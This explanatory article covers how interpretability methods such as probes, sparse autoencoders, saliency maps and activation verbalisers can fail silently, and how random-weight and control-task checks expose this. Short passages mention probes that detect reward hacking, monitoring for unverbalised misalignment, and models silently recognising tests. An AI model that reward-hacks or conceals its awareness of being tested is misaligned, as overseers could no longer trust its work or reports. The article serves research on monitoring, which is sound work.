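# Detecting silent failure in interpretability methods when no ground truth exists

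## What silent failure is and why it is hard to see

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to work out what a neural network represents internally and how it turns an input into an output. A neural network passes numbers that represent a text or an image through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with stored numbers, called weights, and applies a simple function to the result. Training sets the weights, but nobody decides what the numbers produced between input and output should mean. Researchers have therefore built methods that turn those numbers into something a person can follow, such as a label, a highlighted word or a sentence.

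Interpretability methods can be wrong, and usually nobody has the right answer to compare their explanations with. A *silent failure* occurs when a method returns a plausible, well-scoring explanation that does not describe what the network represents or computes. Researchers look for these failures with indirect checks, each of which catches only some of them. They run the method on a network with random weights or one in which they planted a behaviour, or they change something inside the network and see whether the explanation predicted the result.

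### The main methods

An *activation* is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one piece of input. In a language model, each piece is a token (a word or fragment of a word), and an activation can be thousands of numbers long. A *feature* is a property of the input or task that the network represents. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in the space of activations, where an activation lies further along that direction when more of the property is present.

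A *probe* is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a labelled property. For example, a researcher might run a model on a thousand film reviews labelled positive or negative, record an activation for each, and train a probe on most of them. If the probe classifies 90% of the remaining reviews correctly, when guessing would get 50%, the activations contain information about sentiment. Probes are already used as monitors. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes the company built that detect reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits the test for a task instead of doing the task.

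A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary. From an activation x it computes a list of strengths, f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then rebuilds the activation as Vf + c. The SAE learns W, V, b and c. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and discourages the use of many entries, so typically fewer than 1% of the strengths are nonzero. Each entry, called a *latent*, has its own direction and its own set of inputs that activate it. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one latent that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and so seems to stand for mathematics, and another that responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve". Dictionaries commonly have 16,384 to 262,144 latents, which is too many for people to read through, so language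 models label the latents and grade those labels.

*Attribution methods* score how much each part of the input, or each internal component, contributed to an output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines an input token's score as the network's raw score for the output minus its raw score when that token is absent. If a classifier gives "the plot was not good" a score of 3 for "negative", and a score of −1 when a researcher blanks out "not", then "not" receives a score of 4. For images, the result is usually a saliency map, a picture that highlights the highest-scoring pixels.

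An *activation verbaliser* is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. One kind, the activation oracle, answers questions about an activation, such as which word the model is withholding. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced another kind, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Its first half turns an activation into a free description, its second half turns the description back into an activation, and training pushes the rebuilt activation towards the original. In one case study, a model was writing a rhyming couplet, and the NLA's output at the end of the first line already pointed to a candidate for the second rhyme.

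In an *intervention*, a researcher changes an activation during a run and observes the effect on the output. In *activation patching*, the replacement comes from another run. For example, a researcher might run a model on "The capital of Italy is", copy its activation at "Italy" and paste it into a run on "The capital of France is". If the answer switches from Paris to Rome, the pasted activation carried information about the country, and later layers used it. Researchers use interventions to find explanations and to test those found by other methods.

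### Why nobody can look up the answer

Anyone who holds a neural network's weights can compute every activation and repeat any run exactly, but there is no record of what those activations mean. An image classifier is easy to grade because people have already labelled the photographs, whereas no such labels exist for the inside of the network. Kim and colleagues point out that SAE latents come without true explanations, and that the scores researchers give to labels stand in for a reference that does not exist. In its article introducing natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to a wider public, Anthropic concedes that it cannot check an explanation directly because it does not know what an activation encodes. It counts an explanation as good if the activation can be rebuilt from it, which is not the same as the explanation being correct.

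Human judgement is not a substitute for the missing ground truth. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes plausibility, which is how coherent and convincing an explanation seems to its audience, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model does. Some benchmarks ask annotators to highlight the words that justify a verdict and treat those highlights as the correct explanation. This measures whether a method picks out the words a person would have picked. If a network reaches the same verdict through some oddity of its training data, a method that correctly reports this will score worse than one that wrongly reports the annotators' words.

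The gap matters more now than it did a few years ago because developers are turning to these tools where other evidence is lacking. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain fully how networks work, starting from their components. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that models do not put into words. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may catch less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to more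 immediate problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

When a model writes nothing about its motives, researchers have no text against which to check an interpretability tool's reading of them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, point to the system cards (safety reports published with a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5. In these, Anthropic used interpretability tools to investigate questions such as whether a model had recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. Most of the examples include caveats about how far to trust the tool.

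### Loud and silent failures

A silent failure leaves a method's own metrics looking healthy. Many other failures are easy to spot because they show up in those metrics. For example, a probe that scores 51% on a balanced yes-or-no property is barely better than chance, and an SAE with an explained variance of 0.1 recovers only 10% of the variation in the activations. An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, while 0 is no better than always predicting the average activation.

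| Method | A loud failure | A silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Accuracy close to guessing | High accuracy on a property that the network encodes but never uses |
| SAE | Poor reconstruction | Good reconstruction from tidily labelled latents that match nothing the network computes with |
| Attribution method | Scores scattered like noise | A map that lights up the right-looking object although the output depends on something else |
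| Activation verbaliser | Garbled text | A fluent, specific and false description |
| Intervention | No change in the output | The expected change, produced through a pathway the network does not normally use |

*LLMs Explain't* (2026) documents a silent failure in property inference, a technique that predicts meaningful properties from a language model's internal representations. The technique scored well on real features, but it also scored well when the experimenters fed it random or corrupted ones. The high score on the real features therefore could not show that the model had organised its knowledge in the way the technique suggested.

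Examining a single result more closely does not always reveal a silent failure. Kim and colleagues describe pairs of latents that split one concept arbitrarily, so that each responds to only some mathematical terms. Each looks like a clean "mathematics" latent on its own, and only comparing the two exposes the problem. Madsen and colleagues discuss an internal variable labeled "sports" that also holds information about gender. Someone can correctly predict every time how changing the variable will change the output. But because the label is incomplete, anyone who relies on it to judge whether a decision involved gender will get the answer wrong.

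### Four sources of error

"The explanation is wrong" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network that should give the same answers to a chosen set of questions. A researcher makes three choices: the questions (with a weight for each), the forms an explanation may take, and the measure of error. The risk of an explanation e is then its average error,

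L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's true answer to q, the answer e gives to q),

where D is the error measure. A probe fits this scheme, with classifiers as the permitted explanations and misclassification as the error. So does a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components that supposedly does the work. There the question is what the network outputs when everything outside the subset is switched off.

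*Estimation error* comes from finite data and from careless handling of it. The paper takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran the standard analysis, deliberately without correcting for the number of spots tested. The analysis found spots in the brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. With 10,000 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, about 500 will come out "significant" by chance. The same error can arise when researchers correlate a property with hundreds of directions in a network and keep the best, and Méloux and colleagues reproduced it with a language model whose weights were random. Estimation error also includes results that change with the random seed or the choice of dataset.

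*Misspecification* means that even the best explanation of the permitted form fits badly. For example, a network might act on a property that holds when exactly one of two internal units is on. The two units determine the property completely, but no direction represents it, because no straight line separates "exactly one" from "none or both". If the four combinations of the units occur equally often, the best linear probe gets three of them right. Its 75% accuracy is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so a researcher could easily and wrongly conclude that the network represents the property weakly along some direction.

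*Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations fit the available evidence equally well. In a minimal example from Méloux and colleagues, two units, A and B, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. When each candidate circuit is tested by switching off everything outside it, {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output perfectly. A researcher who tries {A} first will get a perfect score and report that A alone produces the output. Preferring smaller circuits rules out {A, B}, which is the correct account, and gives no basis for choosing between {A} and {B}, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

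The fourth source is a *mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed*. High probe accuracy shows that a property can be read off an activation, but researchers often conclude that the network computes or uses the property. For instance, a probe may find parts of speech in a late layer when much of that information was already in the vectors that represent individual words at the input and was carried forward. In attribution, many saliency maps show how the output responds to a tiny change in each input, while the reader wants to know what would happen if the input were removed. For example, if the output is the smaller of x and 1, a tiny change at x = 2 has no effect, so x gets a score of zero, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

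Careful use of ordinary statistics deals with estimation error. Misspecification shows up in the leftover error, provided researchers report it and don't just check that the method beats chance. Comparing results with those from a suitably altered network exposes much of the mismatch between what a method measures and what it is claimed to show. Non-identifiability is harder to deal with because rival explanations have the same score, and more data only makes the estimate of that score more precise. Méloux and colleagues regard it as the deepest of the four problems.

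### Underspecification and overdetermination

Non-identifiability has two origins. The first is *underspecification*, where there is too little evidence to decide between the possible explanations. It mainly affects probes, attribution methods and SAEs, which look for patterns without intervening. If the positive reviews in a dataset are also the longer ones, a probe that tracks length and a probe that tracks sentiment will score alike, and the dataset cannot be used to tell them apart. By slightly altering images, researchers have also changed saliency maps almost at will while keeping the network's output the same, so the output alone cannot have determined the map.

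With *overdetermination*, the cause lies in the network, which contains several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone, as with units A and B. Large networks have a lot of this redundancy. When experimenters disable a component that looked essential, others sometimes compensate, which researchers call the hydra effect. Overdetermination is mainly a problem for methods that do intervene, and it is one reason why searches for circuits can find many incompatible ones for a single behaviour.

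Underspecification and overdetermination also have different remedies. Allowing fewer explanations, for example by keeping probes simple, helps against underspecification. Testing the network with more interventions helps against overdetermination. If a researcher forces A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1. The circuit {B} predicts 0, so this result refutes it. Forcing B to 1 refutes {A} in the same way, and only {A, B} remains. Adding interventions can never enlarge the set of explanations that fit perfectly, but it is hard to know which ones to try. The second pathway is easy to see in the toy network. In a large network, redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that separate them is an open problem.

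Silent failure is possible whether or not a network has one true explanation. Many researchers doubt that there is one, including Méloux and colleagues, who think the right description depends on what someone wants to know. Even on their view, once the questions, the permitted forms of explanation and the error measure are fixed, how well an explanation does is a matter of fact. A researcher who believes in a single true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out.

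### What a passed check is worth

Since nobody can mark an explanation right or wrong directly, a check has to work by being passed more often by sound explanations than by unsound ones. Its strength is the ratio of the two rates:

likelihood ratio = (share of sound explanations that pass) ÷ (share of unsound explanations that pass).

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an explanation is sound after it passes a check are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the pass rate for sound explanations to the pass rate for unsound ones. If the prior odds are even, and 95% of sound explanations and 80% of unsound ones pass, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, and a pass raises confidence from 50% to about 54%. If only 5% of unsound explanations pass, the ratio is 19 and confidence rises to 95%. Sound explanations pass both checks at the same rate, so someone who tested the checks only on explanations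 known to be sound could not tell which was better.

Failing the weaker check lowers confidence from 50% to 20%, because 5% of sound explanations and 20% of unsound ones fail it. A check can therefore be worth running to filter out unsound explanations even if passing it adds almost no confidence. Confidence after a check also depends on the share of explanations that were sound to begin with. If that share is only one in ten, which may be realistic for a method that proposes thousands of labels, passing the stronger check raises confidence to about 68% and passing the weaker one raises it to about 12%.

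At the extreme, every explanation passes and the likelihood ratio is 1. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) rules this out by requiring that any test of a verbaliser be able to refute the explanation. Its example is the description of a model as "deciding to soften bad news", which is highly plausible but could be unfaithful. The paper also requires the test to be independent, meaning that the verbaliser's training could not have adapted to it. Training that selects explanations for a high score also selects the unsound ones that score highly, which raises the denominator of the likelihood ratio. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a refutable claim used to debug a model needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervening on that unit, and clear criteria for success and failure.

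### Negative and positive controls

The rates in the ratio are unknown, because measuring them directly would require a set of explanations already labelled sound or unsound. Researchers usually estimate them with controls instead. A *negative control* is a run on a case where there is nothing to find, such as a network with random weights or a probe trained on shuffled labels, so any finding is false. If 16 of 20 such runs yield an explanation that passes the check, the denominator is roughly 80%. A *positive control* is a run on a case where someone deliberately planted the answer, so any failure to find it is a known error. The most common kind uses a *model organism*, a model deliberately trained to have a known behaviour such as a hidden objective. If the method correctly describes the planted behaviour in 20 such models, and 19 of those 20 explanations pass the check, that is some evidence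 for the 95% in the numerator.

Both estimates come from unusual cases. Méloux and colleagues use "dead salmon" only for an explanation obtained from a system known to contain no relevant mechanism, and they stress that such results reveal only some of the ways explanations mislead. In a positive control, the planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arose by itself, and Karvonen and colleagues note that results on model organisms can vary a good deal with how the model was trained. Most practical uses fall between these cases. The network has been trained and certainly represents something, but the method may have named the wrong thing. Neither control directly measures how often that kind of wrong explanation passes.

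## Running the method on a network with random weights

The simplest negative control is to run an interpretability method on a trained network, replace the learned weights with random numbers, and run the method again on the same inputs. The architecture (the number, size and wiring of the layers) stays the same. If the method involves training a probe or an SAE, the researcher has to train a new one on the random network's activations. If the two results look alike, the original result is no evidence of anything the trained network learned, because the random network learned nothing.

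### Saliency maps and the edge detector

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made this comparison a standard check on methods that explain image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They had noticed that some popular saliency maps look very similar to the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. An edge detector's picture of a bird outlines the bird, and a viewer who knows that the classifier answered "bird" can easily mistake the outline for an explanation.

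Most of the maps they tested start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. GradCAM produces a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the one from guided backpropagation.

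The parameter test came in two forms. In the cascading form, the experimenters randomised the output layer, then the layer below it as well, and so on until no learned weights remained, drawing a new map at every stage. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a large photograph classifier. In the other form, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact, which shows which layers a map depends on. In a separate data test, they shuffled the labels to break their relationship to the images, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. If a method explains CT scans in the same way after the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

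The experimenters measured similarity using Spearman rank correlation between pixel scores, with and without their signs; the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch; and a correlation between summaries of the edges in each map. The plain gradient and GradCAM passed because their maps changed when the weights did. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed the same however many layers the experimenters randomised. Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input gave mixed results. The bird remained visible in their maps after several stages of randomisation and SSIM stayed high, but the rank correlation with signs included fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

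To see where the edges come from, suppose a very small network slides one 3×3 filter over the image, applies ReLU and sums the outputs. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on the filter's weights and the pattern of active units among the nine neighbouring ones. Across a patch of clear sky, that pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At the outline of the bird, the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. This happens with almost any filter, including a random one.

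### Disputes over signs, blank pixels and text

The group had first reported its findings in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result for integrated gradients to two choices in the analysis. Their example was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on black backgrounds. When integrated gradients starts from a black image, every black pixel gets a score of exactly zero in any network, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. These shared zeros raise the rank correlation between two sets of scores. Two unrelated lists of positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of the positions is set to zero in both.

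The other choice was to drop the signs. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell only to about 0.4, because the method multiplies by the image, and two random lists multiplied by the same image correlate at 0.42 when the signs are ignored. With the signs kept, the correlation went to zero. The later paper therefore reports correlations with and without signs. Sundararajan and Taly added that they had not shown the maps to be trustworthy, and they conceded that people look at the picture rather than the numbers. The original complaint still applies when someone looks at an unsigned picture.

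Text models behave differently. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input. On images, leaving it out roughly halved the SSIM between the original maps and those from randomised networks. On a sentiment classifier built from the language model BERT, both versions passed, with similarity close to zero after randomisation. Each word enters the network as a long vector, so a researcher who wants one score per word has to add up the scores along that vector. Positive and negative scores largely cancel, which also removes the imprint of the input. A result from this test therefore applies to a particular combination of method, input type and way of displaying the scores.

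### When both maps are right

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task can by itself make a method fail this test. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A correct map of the trained network highlights the digit, and a map of a random network may well do the same, since nothing else in the image can affect its output. Agreement between these maps is therefore not evidence against the method. The task is a confounder because it affects both the trained network and the images on which the researcher compares the maps.

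Yona and Greenfeld removed the confounding by building tasks in which a trained network and a random one should attend to different things. One network learned to tell whole digits from digits with the bottom half deleted. Two others were shown a digit and a geometric shape together, and one learned to identify the digit while the other learned to identify the change made to the image. For photographs, they put two small pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and always took the label from the espresso's group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso on the trained network and both pictures on a random one. The method passed the test on every task, and because Yona and Greenfeld had designed the tasks, they could also see that its maps were accurate.

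These experiments refute the general claim that guided backpropagation ignores the network. But on ordinary photographs with one object in the middle, a user still can't tell from the map whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld drew the more worrying conclusion that the test may be too weak to help anyone choose between the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, since both pass on suitable tasks.

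### Why noise gets the best score

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) compared the randomisation test with one that blurs the regions a map ranks highest and measures how far the classifier's score drops. Guided backpropagation did clearly better on the blurring test than the gradient methods that beat it under randomisation. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution.

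Part of the discrepancy comes from the similarity measure. For two maps A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2·cov(A, B) + C) ÷ (var(A) + var(B) + C),

where C is a small constant. If the maps are independent noise, their covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which this test counts as an excellent result. A procedure that ignored the network and returned fresh static every time would come out near the top. Gradients in deep networks look a lot like noise, so some of the plain gradient's success may have nothing to do with faithfulness.

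The order of randomisation also matters. Starting at the output and working down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the output cannot depend on it, so a faithful map will leave the lake blank before and after the upper layers are randomised. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups with the same number of activations feed one unit, and every activation in the first group is at least ten times as strong as any in the second. By Binder and colleagues' formula, when random weights give the strong group a positive total, the weak group matches it at most about 3% of the time. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When the experimenters randomised one late layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original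 scores, so a faithful map should have changed only a little. Binder and colleagues concluded that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map, but should not be used to rank methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. One averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing, and randomises from the input upwards. This narrowed the largest SSIM gap between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so averaging out the noise removed only a small part of it. The other repair drops pairwise similarity. It computes the entropy H of the values in a map, a measure of how widely they spread, and reports

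(H with random weights − H with trained weights) ÷ H with trained weights.

A faithful method should get a positive score, because its map should be less orderly when the network's weights are random. A method that always returns noise gets a score of about zero, which removes its unfair advantage.

### Sentiment in a random language model

The check also applies to methods that read activations. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. They correlated the main directions of variation at every layer with whether the review was positive or negative. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment of sentences outside its training data better than chance.

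The correlations come from the same multiple-testing error as in the dead salmon study, and a standard correction should remove them. The probe's accuracy is harder to dismiss because random layers transform the words but preserve information about them, so a probe can learn to associate the transformed version of "awful" with bad reviews.

To deal with the harder problem, Méloux and colleagues replace guessing with random networks as the standard of comparison. The researcher picks a statistic, such as probe accuracy, and computes it for the trained network and for B networks with random weights, repeating the whole analysis each time. The p-value is

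p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) ÷ (B + 1).

If two of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 3/101, or about 0.03. The formula is valid for any B, but p cannot get very small with few random networks. It can fall below 0.05 only with at least 20.

They tried this on three probing results with B = 100:

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin. None was statistically distinguishable from probes on random networks, although later layers showed a rising trend.
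- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers stayed above the random networks, and by much less than they had beaten the baseline of always naming the commonest tag.
- **Locations of places in Pythia-160M, a small open language model.** Here the experimenters kept the learned word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the word vectors alone recovered about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the end, while trained layers raised it slightly, so the final layers did beat the comparison clearly.

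The test shows that beating guessing is not enough to conclude that these layers learned the information. Trained BERT may still contain information about sentiment, but this experiment could not distinguish its contribution from that of random layers. Testing all twelve layers of BERT still requires a correction for twelve tests, and non-identifiability remains, which is why Méloux and colleagues call the removal of dead salmon a low bar. Causal methods also need the comparison, because researchers have found neat causal explanations in random networks.

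### Choosing what to randomise

Full randomisation is only one possible comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several others, and each answers a different question.

| Comparison network | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input | Did the result need any training? |
| Layers random, word vectors learned | What training put into the word vectors | Do the layers add anything to the word vectors? |
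| One block of layers reinitialised | Everything learned elsewhere | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Activations at one layer randomly rotated | All distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on particular units? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | When in training did the result appear? |

A comparison can be worthless if it doesn't suit the claim being tested. Rotating the activations is a fair test of the claim that unit 512 represents sentiment, because the rotation mixes that unit with all the others. But it doesn't test a linear probe, because a new probe can rotate its direction to match and score exactly as before. Even among sensible comparisons, the choice can matter a lot, as the place-name result shows. The trained network seems to contain a map of the world when compared with guessing, but comparing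 it with random layers on top of learned word vectors shows that most of that map was already in the word vectors.

Sometimes the right comparison uses the trained network itself rather than one with random weights. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, studied attention heads, the components that let a language model combine information from different tokens. A head computes a vector for each token and outputs a weighted mix of them, and this output tends to point the same way as the current token's own vector. Because a trained model's vectors may all lean in similar directions, Basavaraj and Kumar also compared the output with the vectors of randomly chosen earlier tokens in the same text. Across nine models, this background similarity accounted for 48% to 63% of the alignment with the current token's vector. A random network could not have provided that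 figure, because the background similarity comes from the trained model's own vectors.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, brought the test to SAEs. They used the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained a separate SAE on the activations of each layer they studied. They did this for the trained model and for four altered versions:

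- every weight matrix redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance as the original;
- the same, but with the learned word vectors kept;
- the model's actual starting weights, from before any training;
- the trained model fed a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

The last of these was the control that ought to fail, since it leaves no consistent input to find.

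For each SAE, they drew 100 latents at random and had a language model describe each one from text that activates it. The model was then given passages with certain tokens marked and used the description to classify whether the marks were in the right places. The automated interpretability score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance.

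In the largest model, scores for the trained network and all three networks with random weights overlapped, while the random-input control stayed near chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar. Heap and colleagues got qualitatively similar results when they trained the SAEs on ten times as much data in two models, and when they varied the dictionary size in a third. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, and earlier researchers had found that such scores separate trained from random one-layer transformers. Others had found that SAEs extract much more structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. The failure therefore doesn't occur in every model, but it was clearest in the largest one tested, and researchers mostly want to use SAEs on even larger models.

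The latents themselves differed between the random and trained networks. In one random network, a latent at layer 20 responded to the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The describing model labelled it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, although the latent was responding to a fragment of spelling. In the trained network, a latent at layer 8 was active on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

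Heap and colleagues proposed to measure this difference in abstractness with token entropy. They take the passages that activate a latent most and work out the share p of its total activation that falls on each distinct token. The entropy is

H = −Σ p log p.

A latent that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0, while one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks it stayed low. It was highest in the random-input control, whose latents respond to nothing coherent, so high entropy alone doesn't indicate abstraction. The trained model differed in having a group of latents with both high entropy and a high interpretability score, which responded to many different words that one description still covered. Heap and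 colleagues present this measure as a proof of concept, and a latent that responds to ten spellings of one word would also score well on it.

### What a random network really contains

One reply to these experiments is that a finding in a random network can still be true. Text has structure of its own, and random weights preserve much of it. Suppose an input vector x combines a few active properties from a long list z, so that x = Dz plus a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z plus noise. The same few properties are active and only their directions have changed, so an SAE that recovers them has found real structure in the input. Heap and colleagues raise this point and suggest that their SAEs may be faithfully describing the simple computation that a random network performs.

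Random layers may also add structure of their own. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network, using some inputs that were plain noise and others that were built from a few active properties. An SAE could reconstruct the outputs from few latents almost as easily for the noise as for the structured inputs. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

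The reply is right about some claims and wrong about others. It is true that a latent in the random network is active on the token "Stark", but false that the network has formed a concept of authority. A random network has learned nothing, though its activations still carry information about the input. If a researcher treats every convincing result from random weights as a false discovery, the resulting error rate is fair for claims about what training produced but too high for claims about what information is present. Most published interpretations are claims about what training produced, because readers mostly want to know what a network has learned.

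### What a pass and a fail are worth

If a method fails this test, its result, as measured, cannot support a claim about what the network learned from this data, so it can't be used to debug the network or to decide whether training has given the network a hidden goal. The output may still be true of the trained network. A probe can correctly find parts of speech in random BERT, and two similar maps can both be correct, as in Yona and Greenfeld's digits example. Before discarding a method, a researcher should check whether the inputs allowed the trained and random results to differ. A partial fail is more useful if the researcher reports how far the trained network's result exceeds the random network's, and not only how far it exceeds chance.

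A pass means only that the result depends on the weights in some way. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the cascading test to its own image classifier, HiT. It finds low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". But a method with a bug that reversed the sign of every score, so that evidence for an answer appeared as evidence against it, would have passed with the same figures, because reversing both maps leaves the correlation between them unchanged.

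## Control experiments for probes

High probe accuracy can have several causes. The probe may have learned the task itself, using the activations only to identify the word. The activations may encode the probed property in a form that a simple probe can read. The network may also use the property to produce its output, which is what people usually want to know. Comparing a trained network with a random one shows how much of the accuracy depended on training, but doesn't separate these cases. Other controls keep the trained network and change the labels, how the probe is scored, or the activations.

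### Random labels for every word

A probe that assigns parts of speech to words in newspaper text could score well without using any grammatical information from the network. Many words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe that recognises individual words could memorise a list of them ("table" is a noun, "of" is a preposition). Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe learns such lists. For their control task, they gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept it for every occurrence, so "table" might have tag 12 throughout. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so the probe can get them right only by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

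They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model that computes two layers of activations on top of its word vectors. On the first of these layers, they found:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear one on real tags, but it learns arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Low selectivity shows that the probe could have memorised the real tags, not that it did. Shrinking the hidden layer raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, did not reliably raise it.

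Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The same probe nearly matched the second layer's accuracy on an untrained network that received ELMo's learned word vectors (96.3%), but its selectivity was only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained network and the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to decode from those representations.

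*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks give each word the same tag in every sentence, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb. The best a probe can do is memorise each word's tag, so the control tests for only that shortcut. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Such a small gap suggests low selectivity, but other tests in the paper ranked the probe as the most selective. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations can't themselves help a probe predict random labels.

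Researchers can adapt the control to whichever shortcut seems likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so that position doesn't help the probe tell which of them are labeled as successes.

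That paper measures selectivity in AUC (also written AUROC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, while a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank negatives above positives. All 50 of the paper's main probes had a higher AUC than the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, so their scores depended on more than position.

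### Counting bits instead of errors

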